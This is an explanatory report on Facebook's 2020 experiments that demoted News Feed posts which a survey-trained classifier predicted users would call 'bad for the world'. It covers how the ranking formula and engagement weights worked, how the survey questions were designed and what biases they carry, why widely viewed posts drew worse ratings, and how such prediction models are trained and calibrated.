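# Facebook's 2020 "bad for the world" experiments: a survey-trained classifier in the News Feed

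## What was reported, and how the News Feed worked in 2020

"P(Bad for the World)" was a series of experiments on Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts that appears when a user opens the site. Facebook staff first asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if many people had seen it. The staff then trained a machine-learning model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts lower in the feed. In early tests people saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team tried a second version, which moved more posts down, but each by less. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce how often they opened Facebook or how long they spent there, and the company approved it. Engineers and data scientists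 posted the results on Facebook's internal network in November 2020. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described them in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, published in the New York Times on 24 November.

"P(Bad for the World)" means the probability that a user would call a given post bad for the world. Facebook was then the name of both the company and the site. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021 and shortened "News Feed" to "Feed" in 2022.

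### From a thousand posts to a ranked list

Facebook (2021) published an engineering account of its ranking system on 26 January, two months after the Times article. Three of its managers, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), published a plainer version, *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, the same month. Both are the company's descriptions of its own product. They omit the weights and barely cover demotion, but they were published close to the time of the experiments and are specific about the order of steps.

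When a user opened Facebook, the system first collected every undeleted post that a friend, group or Page connected to the user had shared since the last login. It added recent posts that the user had not scrolled down to on earlier visits, and some posts that the user had seen but that had since started a conversation among friends. On average, this produced more than 1,000 candidate posts per user per day. Few people read that many, so a post's place in the list largely determined whether the user saw it.

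The system then ran what Facebook calls integrity processes to determine whether any of the company's measures against harmful content applied to a post. A lightweight model cut the pool to about 500 posts. Larger neural networks scored each of the 500 separately, and the system ranked the posts by score. A final pass adjusted the mix of content so that users would not see one video after another.

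Most of the personalisation happened in the scoring. For each post, models estimated how likely this viewer was to like it, comment on it, share it and so on, using such facts as the type of post, its age and how often the viewer had dealt with its author before. The ranking score was a weighted sum of those estimates:

$$V_{ijt} = w_{ijt1}Y_{ijt1} + w_{ijt2}Y_{ijt2} + \dots + w_{ijtk}Y_{ijtk}$$

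In this formula, *i* is the post, *j* is the viewer and *t* is the time. Each *Y* is the predicted probability of one action, and its *w* is the value Facebook put on that action. The weights could differ between viewers, because some people express themselves by liking and others by commenting. An action that a viewer almost never takes has a *Y* close to zero, so it hardly affects the score.

In the example below, a like has a weight of 1, a reshare without added text has a weight of 5, and a substantial comment has a weight of 30. The probabilities are invented.

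| Post | Like (×1) | Reshare (×5) | Comment (×30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15 |

The News Feed ranks the political argument above the photo, even though the viewer is four times as likely to like the photo. Most of the gap between their scores comes from a two-percentage-point difference in the chance of a comment.

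A demotion lowers a post's score without removing the post. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe the usual method across the industry: platforms add terms they call integrity signals to the engagement sum, which raise or penalise posts that moderation systems have flagged. At Facebook a demotion could halve a post's score, according to the Washington Post's reading of leaked documents, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarised. Halving 1.15 gives 0.575, which puts the political argument just below the photo. A post that started at 5 would drop to 2.5 and stay above both, and the Washington Post noted that very high-scoring posts did survive demotion in this way. Roose and colleagues did not report how Facebook calculated the "bad for the world" demotion.

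Facebook also said that it surveyed people about whether a post was worth their time or an interaction was meaningful, and used the answers to help decide how much weight to give each prediction. Survey answers were therefore already part of ranking before the experiments. The experimenters' new step was to ask people about the world instead of their own experience.

According to Meta's current description, Feed still gathers posts, makes predictions using over 100 models, and combines those predictions into one score. Meta also says that some of the predictions concern whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution.

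### Meaningful social interactions

The weights of 1, 5 and 30 in the example come from "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar acts. Facebook reorganised the feed around this metric in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reports a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

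Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the scale for meaningful social interactions (MSI) in the first half of 2018, taken from an internal note. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a "significant" comment, which could have as few as five different words, earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. MSI counted interactions that had taken place, while the ranking score added up interactions that might take place, so the two sets of weights did not have to match exactly. But the ranking was meant to produce as much MSI as possible.

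Facebook kept revising the point scale. Staff planned to cut the "angry" reaction, already down to 1.5 points, to zero on about 1 October 2020. By then the company's data scientists had been warning about side effects for two years. Hagey and Horwitz quote memos in which researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The team therefore tested its "bad for the world" model on a feed that Facebook's researchers knew rewarded argument.

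### Testing a change, and two things to measure

Facebook tests ranking changes on a subset of users before launching them; a spokeswoman told Metz that this was standard practice and that MSI had gone through three such tests. The usual design is the A/B test, in which the company gives the changed product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Because the groups are chosen at random, any difference between their averages that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Analysts can compare any number of outcomes in the same test, but if one improves while another gets worse, the statistics don't determine which should count for more.

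Roose and colleagues wrote of "experiments" and "tests" but did not describe the design. We can safely infer that these were A/B tests, since the team could hardly have blamed the new model for a fall in visits without a comparison group.

Engagement means clicking, liking, commenting on, sharing, or spending time on posts. Retention is whether and how often people come back to Facebook. Facebook tracked retention partly through sessions, where each session is one opening of Facebook. Someone who visits once a day and leaves twenty comments has high engagement but few sessions.

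The difference is also technical. A model can predict comments post by post, and those predictions can go straight into the ranking formula. A decision to open the app again tomorrow isn't tied to any one post, so a platform that wants return visits has to pursue them indirectly. Thorburn and colleagues note that some companies use an algorithm to choose the engagement weights so that the whole sum serves an overriding metric such as retention.

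MSI and sessions did not always move together at Facebook. MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018, including the number of people using Facebook daily, according to an internal note that Metz read. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. A change could also hurt both. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin summarise a leaked report on turning off video autoplay. Its author thought the change might be good for users' well-being but hard to launch because of the immediate damage to MSI and sessions.

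Staff who wanted to reduce harmful content also considered how their changes would affect growth. A leaked Facebook planning note describes a test that would reduce the distribution of posts that had passed through a chain of several reshares. The team planned to judge the test by its effects on inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

### November 2020

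The "bad for the world" results appeared on Facebook's internal network in the weeks after the American presidential election of 3 November, while staff were arguing about a different change to the feed. Roose and colleagues report that employees had shown Zuckerberg evidence of election misinformation going viral, as Donald Trump was calling the vote rigged. The employees proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", or N.E.Q., a secret score that Facebook assigned to news publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. N.E.Q. normally played a minor part in ranking. Several days after the election, Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight, as one of the "break glass" measures the company had prepared for a contested result.

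Employees told the Times that large mainstream publishers such as CNN and NPR became much more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart, on the right, and Occupy Democrats, on the left, became less visible. Outsiders could check this only roughly. Media Matters, a progressive advocacy group, compared interactions before and after the election and found that CNN's rose by roughly 30 per cent, while Breitbart's fell 13 per cent and Occupy Democrats' fell 30 per cent. Those figures fit the employees' account, but interactions are a poor measure of how many people saw something. Interactions per post also rose 9 per cent for both partisan pages, so part of their decline came from posting less.

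At a staff meeting the week after the election, workers asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, told reporters that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said the company might roll them back but would learn from them. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2023) also described the N.E.Q. measure as temporary and said it could use the measure again.

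The Times reported both changes in one article, which makes them easy to confuse. The N.E.Q. change was an emergency measure that treated publishers according to Facebook's judgement of their journalism. The "bad for the world" model acted on individual posts, using a prediction of what ordinary users would say about them, and the version the company approved was a regular change to the product. Both came when employees were becoming more pessimistic about Facebook's effect on the world. In an internal survey that November, only about half thought the effect was good, down from close to three-quarters earlier in 2020.

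### What is not publicly known

Nearly everything public about the experiments comes from a few paragraphs in the Times. Those paragraphs have a good, if limited, basis, because the reporters reviewed and quoted from a written summary that the team had posted for colleagues. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, objected that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making authority. That objection matters more for the article's claims about executives' motives than for test results that staff had written down.

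The Times article does not report how many users were in the tests, which countries they lived in or how long the tests ran. It also omits how many people answered the survey, how accurate the model was, how far it moved posts down and who approved the second version. The most serious omission is the size of the fall in sessions. A company with more than two billion users can run tests large enough to detect very small differences, so "a decrease in sessions" could mean a loss of a few per cent or of a few hundredths of one per cent. The size of the loss affects how to judge the decision to try something milder.

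More details may be in the Facebook Papers, over 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the company's civic integrity team, disclosed in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a list of documents published at Gizmodo by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes one titled "How Much of News Feed is Good (or Bad) For The World?". It also includes a plan that *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes as a timeline of demotion experiments from the second half of 2020. Gizmodo's short summaries don't include the missing figures. The natural place to look for them is FBarchive, a curated collection of the same papers built by Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab and the Shorenstein Center.

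According to Penguin Random House's description of *Broken Code*, a later book by the Journal's Jeff Horwitz, the loss from fixing the platform was "often measured in tenths of a percent of user engagement". This suggests the rough scale, but it refers to fixes in general, and to engagement rather than sessions. The Forward's *How Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg created history’s most dangerous golem* reviews another later book, by Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel, who was one of the three Times reporters. The review mentions an experiment in which feeds tuned for bad news kept people on Facebook longer than feeds tuned for good news. This may be a loose retelling of "P(Bad for the World)", but it may equally be a different test, since the review describes time on the site and the Times reported a fall in how often people opened it.

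## What users were asked, and which posts they called bad for the world

Two slightly different versions of the survey question are public. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives it as "Is this kind of post good for the world?", citing a 2021 article in Slate. Roose and colleagues reported that users judged particular posts from their own feeds as "good for the world" or "bad for the world".

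The difference matters a little because a user asked about "this kind of post" may be judging a whole class of posts. Someone could find a friend's party photo harmless and still think that party photos during a lockdown are bad for the world. Neither source lists the possible answers, but there was probably a neutral one, because Facebook's staff reported the shares of "good" and "bad" answers separately, as GFTW and BFTW, which would have been redundant if users had only those two options. If so, a post that few people called good wasn't necessarily one that many people called bad.

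Facebook had for years run a similar-sounding poll about whether Facebook itself "is good for the world". Quartz reported in early 2017 that the survey was appearing prominently on users' home screens. Newsday described it in 2018, with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Facebook said that versions of it went back to 2012. The poll measured the company's reputation, and its answers couldn't be used to rank posts because they weren't tied to any particular post.

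| Question | What the user judges | Whose benefit | Use in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Facebook good for the world? | The company or site | Everyone's | None |
| Was this post worth your time? | One post | The viewer's own | Moves similar posts up or down |
| Is this kind of post good for the world? | One post, or posts like it | Everyone's | Moves posts predicted to be "bad" down |

Facebook had already surveyed users about individual posts in 2015. Tas and Chiraphadhanakul described the survey in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*. Users saw two posts and picked the one they would rather have in their feed. Some viral posts, including hoaxes, got many likes, comments and reshares but lost these comparisons, and Facebook began to rank such posts lower. The survey measured what users wanted to see, not whether they thought a post was bad for the world.

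### Liking a post and approving of it

A person can like a post without thinking it is good for the world. For example, a viewer who dislikes a politician might laugh at a short video edited to make the politician seem to forget which country the speech is about, click "like" and send it to a sister. The viewer would say yes to "Do you like this post?" but may well say no to "Is this kind of post good for the world?", because the clip is misleading and the viewer thinks having so many of them makes politics worse. Nothing the viewer did on the site would reveal that second opinion, so the ranking models described earlier would learn from the like and the share and show this viewer more such clips.

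People in the industry have seen this gap in their own data. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several participants said that users often gave significantly different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They had also seen differences between users' answers about whether a post angered them and whether it would anger other people. The paper does not give the size of these differences.

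A user who called a post "bad for the world" may partly have been saying politely that they disliked it. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions because people are reluctant to describe themselves. For example, someone who won't admit to being angry may say that a post would anger others. The user may instead have meant the answer literally, as a belief about the post's effects on people who believe it, imitate it or become its targets. The viewer of the doctored clip fits this second reading, since that viewer enjoyed the clip. Facebook could not tell from an answer alone which reading was correct.

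### Why Facebook used this question

According to a 2020 internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the question was "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". So although it was phrased like an opinion poll, staff wanted the answers to train a system that would rank some posts lower in the feed.

The question is an odd fit for its stated purpose, because "unwanted negative experiences" are the viewer's own and the question is about everybody. Staff could have asked viewers about their own bad experiences directly. *Ranking by Engagement*, by the economist Cunningham, who was also the lead author of the workshop paper, suggests a likely reason they didn't. Platforms that asked users directly about nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech were often disappointed, because users were fairly positive about this material. Asking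 about viewers' own tastes would therefore have given Facebook little reason to demote it. People can enjoy a post and still say it is bad for the world.

Former employees have given a more specific reason, saying that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues report this second-hand, citing earlier writing by Cunningham, so it is one line of testimony. It is plausible, though, because several platforms at the workshop described working this way.

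To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose staff have 200 posts that fact-checkers have rated false and 200 ordinary ones, and they try two questions on users. Users say that 30 per cent of the false posts and 25 per cent of the ordinary ones were not worth their time. They call 40 per cent of the false posts and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones bad for the world. The second question separates false posts from ordinary ones much better, so staff keep it. They can then ask it about millions of posts that no fact-checker will ever review.

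A survey question about the viewer's own benefit, with no moral content, could also help reduce views of some posts that people call bad for the world. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" survey when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Cameron and colleagues list an internal launch note on raising "civic" posts that were worth users' time, which is probably about the same project. The test was short and the figure covers only misinformation, so it is weak evidence about the wider range of things people call bad for the world.

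"Worth your time" is less useful for deciding which posts to demote, however. Workshop participants said that it is hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that most posts easily qualify as "worth your time". YouTube dealt with the same problem by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", which helps to find the best videos. A team looking for the worst posts needs a question that people are willing to answer with a plain negative, such as "bad for the world".

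### The objection that the question was a pretext

If Facebook chose the question because the answers matched its own misinformation measures, then the answers are poor independent evidence that those measures are right. Cunningham and colleagues worry that a platform can try out wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Staff could decide what they want to demote, look for a survey question that picks it out, and then tell critics that users asked for the change. Cunningham thinks platforms have an ongoing motive to do this. Advertisers, politicians and the press attack them both for carrying harmful material and for making political judgments about what is harmful, so they act through proxies and justify the result by pointing to what users prefer.

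The workshop paper also contains the reply that surveys can make demotion more legitimate, because users get to say which posts they consider low in quality, and their answers can show that a company's existing measures were sound. The wording of a question does not create people's opinions. If users called a hoax bad for the world, they presumably thought it was, whatever Facebook's reason for asking. The alternative was for employees to define a bad post themselves.

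In documents submitted to the US Senate, Bejar (2023), a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram, gives another reason to start from users' judgments. Bejar and colleagues at Instagram proposed setting goals for reducing bad experiences "as defined by the users themselves", because many of those experiences broke no company rule. A classifier trained to detect rule violations would miss them.

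The dispute is about whether users who called a post "bad for the world" were authorising Facebook to demote it. A user can believe that a post is bad for the world and still believe that Facebook should not hide it from others. The survey answers therefore show that demotion drew on users' opinions of posts, but not that users had approved it. Nobody has reported that Facebook asked them, "Should we show this to fewer people?" The Pew Research Center found Americans fairly evenly split on a related question, whether algorithms that look for false information on social media are good or bad for society, with Republicans particularly opposed.

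Basing a change on users' opinions did not reliably protect it from political trouble inside Facebook. Cameron and colleagues describe an internal post from August 2019 about an update to favour "high quality" news, which used polls of users to measure trust in each news source. Facebook dropped the update to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias. Roose and colleagues report a similar case involving "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. Staff built an algorithm to demote these posts. Two people familiar with the discussions said the company limited it to groups after its policy team found that applying it to pages would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the integrity executive, disputed this and said the tool could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments. Facebook still approved the milder "bad for the world" model, and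 the Times article mentions no political objection to it.

### How far the answers can be trusted

A small share of users does most of the liking and commenting, and some people report posts to hurt an opponent. A post-level survey like Facebook's is less exposed to both problems, because such surveys normally go to a random sample of users and posts, and an organised group cannot easily flood them. The results can still be biased, because people can ignore a survey, and those who answer may feel more strongly than those who don't.

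Users' answers to a simple question can also reflect real features of what they read. In 2019 Facebook asked users in 20 countries whether a comment was of high or low quality. Comments rated high quality tended to have less bullying and incivility and more "love" reactions, and models built on the answers reportedly performed well in languages other than English. This is encouraging for the general method, but a comment's quality is easier to judge than a post's effect on the world, which the user cannot see.

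It is also unclear what people mean by their answers. A user who taps "bad for the world" on a news report about a massacre may mean the massacre, the report, or the habit of filling feeds with such reports. This was a serious problem in 2020, when much of the most widely seen news concerned a pandemic and a bitter election. If users were judging the events rather than the posts, a model trained on their answers would learn to demote accurate news about those events. Facebook could have checked by asking some users to explain their answers, but the published accounts do not mention such a check.

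Partisanship might also have affected the answers. A Democrat might call nearly any post by a Republican politician bad for the world, and a Republican might do the same to a Democrat's posts. If the two groups were the same size and equally harsh, their answers would partly cancel when averaged over many posts. But if one group were larger, used Facebook more or answered more surveys, the average would be biased against the other party's posts. None of the published findings breaks down the "good for the world" answers by party, so the size of this effect is unknown.

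One remedy is to count a post as bad only when people of different views agree that it is. In 2022 Facebook found that it could identify low-quality material by adding up the negative reactions each posting account received from a diverse set of users. There is no report that the 2020 team weighted its survey answers this way.

### What American adults call bad for the world

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has asked the public a similar question. Its report *What on social media is bad for the world?* covers surveys up to February 2024, when one in three US adults said they had seen content they considered bad for the world on at least one platform they used. That share had fallen between March and October 2023 and then risen, but it was still lower than a year earlier.

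X, formerly Twitter, had the highest rate of users who had seen content they considered bad for the world. Facebook came second, even after its rate fell significantly over the year. LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, WhatsApp and text messaging were among the services with the lowest rates. About one in four X users had seen political content they considered bad for the world. On Nextdoor, a network for neighbourhoods, people more often mentioned crime and local news.

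More than one in five US adults said they had seen content they thought would mislead people, and about as many had seen content they thought would increase hate, fear or anger between groups. More than one in six thought content they had seen would increase political polarisation, and a similar share thought it would raise the risk of violence. X was the only platform where the share of users who feared an increase in violence was significantly higher than a year earlier.

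The figures for topics are less reliable. The report gives local news, politics, health and crime the same four percentages as the four feared effects, from 22.7% down to 16.5%, which looks like a copying error. It also ranks local news first in one passage and politics first in another. It is safe to say that all four topics came up often and personal finance rarely did.

These answers help show what people may mean when they call a post bad for the world. Most of the effects respondents chose are harms to other people or to relations between groups, which is what "for the world" should mean. The evidence is limited because respondents chose effects from a list and recalled past experiences, whereas Facebook asked about a particular post.

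"One in three adults" also gives no idea of how much of a feed is bad. Suppose that one post in 5,000 is bad for the world and that a person scrolls past 2,000 posts. The chance of meeting at least one bad post is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.33$$

or one in three. The rate of one in 5,000 is realistic for some kinds of content: Meta estimated that hate speech made up about two of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2022. A large share of people can therefore report bad content even when it makes up a tiny share of what they see.

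### Posts that very many people saw

Facebook's own survey measured the share of bad posts directly, and staff compared that share across posts with different reach. They found that "good for the world" answers were less common than average, and "bad for the world" answers more common, among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues quote this finding from a 2020 document, without percentages for either answer. The document may be the internal note "How Much of News Feed is Good (or Bad) For The World?", which Cameron and colleagues list by title. Some employees told the Times the finding alarmed them.

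A calculation, again with invented figures, shows why it might. Suppose the top 2 per cent of posts receive half of all views, and users call 15 per cent of these posts bad, against 5 per cent of the rest. Bad posts would then make up 5.2 per cent of all posts but receive 10 per cent of views. This also makes demotion attractive, since a team could remove much of what people disliked by acting on a small number of posts.

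The staff's finding was also relevant to a public argument. Journalists had been using CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook, to list the posts with the most reactions and comments, and partisan pages ranked high on those lists. Facebook (2020) replied that November that likes and comments "don't equate to reach", and that posts by pages were a minority of what people saw. Both points are fair, but the staff's finding was also unflattering, and it was about reach, the measure Facebook preferred.

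Later data from outside the survey are consistent with its finding. Facebook began publishing lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, and the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, checked those from 2021 and 2022. Between 60 and 80 per cent failed a basic test because the account was anonymous, the material was copied, the pages behind it used spam tactics, or the post broke Facebook's rules. Copied material isn't necessarily bad for the world, so this supports the survey finding only loosely. Meta says it responded by strengthening measures against unrelated links and posts that beg for likes and comments, and that the top posts of the third quarter of 2022 contained no violations.

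The staff's finding was also about far more than twenty posts. On a site of Facebook's size, the top 1 per cent must run to millions. In its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), Meta still stresses that even its most-viewed posts reach only a small percentage of all viewers.

### Why popular posts might be worse

Zuckerberg offered one explanation in 2018, writing that posts tend to draw more engagement the closer they come to the limit of what Facebook allows, even from users who later say they disliked them. Massachi (2022) applies this to feeds in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*. Outright misinformation draws more engagement than exaggeration, and a fight draws more than a verbal argument. Models that predict engagement learn this pattern, so the share of harmful posts should rise with the ranking score. Facebook found evidence of this in a 2019 internal analysis, where posts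 with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. An employee quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* also concluded that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic".

Resharing is another explanation. Most posts that reach millions of people have spread through reshares or come from accounts with huge followings, and people often reshare a post because it is hostile. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. In a separate meta-analysis of Twitter messages, each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12 per cent more likely to be shared. If those effects multiply, three such words make a message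 about 40 per cent more likely to be shared. Workshop participants said that the conflict between quality and engagement was especially strong for posts with long reshare chains.

Some people exploit this. In 2019 Facebook found that a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users had administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. These administrators mostly reposted material that had drawn high engagement elsewhere.

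It is also possible that popular posts are no worse than others and simply reach more critics. Suppose 5 per cent of a politician's supporters call a joke bad for the world, and 45 per cent of opponents do. The joke's BFTW rate is 5 per cent while only supporters see it, and rises to 25 per cent once opponents make up half the audience. Similarly, a family photo seen by forty relatives gets kind ratings because few critics see it.

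This last explanation would make demotion harder to defend, because Facebook would be penalising posts for reaching people outside their usual audience. But posts with mixed audiences aren't always bad. In Facebook's 2020 study of comment ranking, material that engaged politically diverse users tended to be of much higher quality than material that engaged users on one side. The company could have distinguished between the explanations by showing the same panel of users a random mix of popular and obscure posts. If the panel rated the popular ones worse, the cause would be the posts rather than their audience.

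### Ranking had already chosen the posts

Users could only rate posts that the News Feed had shown them, which makes it hard to work out why popular posts got bad ratings. For example, a hypothetical feed could choose from four equally common kinds of post and show any post that is engaging or of good quality.

| Kind of post | Engaging? | Good quality? | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
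| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No |

Across all four kinds, engagement and quality are unrelated, since half of the engaging posts and half of the dull ones are good. Among the posts people see, half of the engaging ones and all of the dull ones are good. An analyst who looked only at the feed would conclude that engaging posts are worse, but the pattern appears only because the feed hides kind D. Facebook's real feed combined engagement predictions with quality measures, so Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the underlying relationship from the posts users saw. Workshop participants nevertheless thought there was often enough other evidence to infer that engagement and quality really do conflict.

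When researchers gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The chronological feed lacked the ordinary feed's quality measures as well as its engagement ranking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

A post's reach depended on Facebook's choices. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) studied how shares turned into views. For the same number of shares, sources with higher credibility scores received more views, and shares predicted views less well for posts with intensely partisan audiences. During the emergency measures around the 2020 election, the penalty for partisan audiences doubled. So by that time the ranking was already limiting the reach of some posts that users might have called bad, and the link between reach and BFTW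 could have been stronger without those measures.

Even with these caveats, the descriptive finding holds that users gave worse ratings to the posts that most people saw. This was enough to justify testing a demotion, but it didn't show whether changing the engagement weights or slowing down reshares would have worked better.

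## Predicting the answer for posts nobody was asked about

Facebook could ask users about only a tiny fraction of the posts they saw, but its ranking system had to score every candidate post. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has published figures that show how large this gap can be. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5 per cent of video views and that users click on fewer than 2 per cent of those questions, so it gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who saw 200 posts a day would answer one question about every seven weeks.

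Facebook has not published the features, architecture or accuracy of the model that predicted answers for posts not included in the survey. Similar models that Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou have described since are the best guides to how it probably worked.

### From answers to a probability

Training starts with a table in which each row records one user's survey answer about one post. The answer becomes the label, which is 1 for "bad for the world" and 0 for anything else. The other columns, called features, contain facts that the company has about every post. They usually cover the post itself (its topic, its wording, whether it is a video), its author (how often people hide that author's posts), the viewer (country, past activity) and early reactions (angry emojis, comments, the speed of resharing). A classifier finds the combinations of features that tended to go with a label of 1, then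 uses them to predict labels for posts nobody was surveyed about.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta describe a later model of this kind in fairly full detail. They asked people in a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They showed the question at random, even after videos that people had skipped, so that the answers would cover material people avoid. They labelled the two "likely" answers 1 and the two "unlikely" answers 0, and dropped the neutral ones, which had made the model worse. They then fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

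Their features included the main ranking system's predictions of what the viewer would do. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the same approach for Reels, the company's short videos. A small survey model takes its inputs from a large model already trained on likes, shares and viewing time, so the small model needs few survey answers. Facebook already had such predictions for News Feed posts in 2020 and could have used them in the same way.

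Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make its errors on the labelled rows as small as possible. The usual measure of error is log loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *y* is the label (1 or 0) and *p* is the predicted probability of a 1. If a user called a post bad, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. If users call 30 out of 100 nearly identical posts bad, the loss is smallest when the model gives each of them 0.3.

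A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates, so that among posts it scores at 0.3, users call 30 per cent bad. Calibration matters because a rule such as "demote everything above 0.5" has a different effect if users object to only a fifth of the posts that score 0.5. TikTok checks calibration by dividing the average prediction by the actual rate and subtracting 1. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, found that a TikTok model overpredicted complaints about sexual content by about 15 per cent. Passing this check isn't enough, because a model that gave every post the average rate would pass without being able to tell any two posts apart.

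Part of TikTok's error arose because users who answer surveys are not typical of all users. The TikTok team trained a second model to predict whether a user would respond, and gave more weight to answers from users who were unlikely to. An answer from someone with a 1 per cent chance of responding counted twice as much as one from someone with a 2 per cent chance. This cut the overprediction from 15 to 2 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues also weighted their answers for non-response. Nobody has reported whether Facebook did so in 2020.

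### One prediction per viewer, or one per post

Facebook has not said whether its model predicted each viewer's answer or the average answer of everyone who might see the post. The name "P(Bad for the World)" could describe either.

The choice makes a large difference for divisive posts. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the politician's supporters and 45 per cent of opponents would call the joke bad. If the two groups are the same size, a per-post model would give the joke a score of 0.25 for everyone, while a per-viewer model would give it 0.05 for a supporter and 0.45 for an opponent. If Facebook demoted posts that scored above 0.3, it would demote the joke only for opponents under the per-viewer model and for nobody under the per-post model. With a cut-off of 0.2, the per-post model would lead Facebook to demote the joke for everyone, including supporters, 95 per cent of whom would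 not call it bad.

Predicting each viewer's answer spares people the posts they object to, but it leaves a hoax in the feeds of those who believe it. That is an odd result for a question about what is bad for the world, since a hoax does much of its harm through its believers. Predicting one answer per post works more like a vote, which reduces the hoax's reach among believers too but lets a majority's opinion decide what a minority sees.

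Facebook's ranking formula already used predictions made for each viewer, as do the company's later feedback models. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a person would click "Show More" or "Show Less" on a post. It converts the person's profile and recent activity into one list of numbers and the post into another, then makes its prediction from both. These precedents make it more likely, though not certain, that the 2020 model also made predictions for each viewer.

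Per-viewer predictions are harder to check, because few people answer twice. TikTok has a survey similar to Facebook's that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. Yu and colleagues tested their model of the answers using AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen objectionable video above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would get 0.5. Their best model reached 0.81 across all survey answers. To test it within each user's own feed, they had to use reports and dislikes in place of answers, and it reached only 0.71. That substitution may explain some of the drop. But a model can also do well overall by learning which people complain a lot, and this doesn't help it choose between two posts for the same person.

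### How accurate such models are

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual survey answers, though some did better. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance in the answers. The correlation is weak partly because a single answer depends on mood, attention and other things no model has data on. A platform can still use such weak predictions to find a group of posts that is much worse than average.

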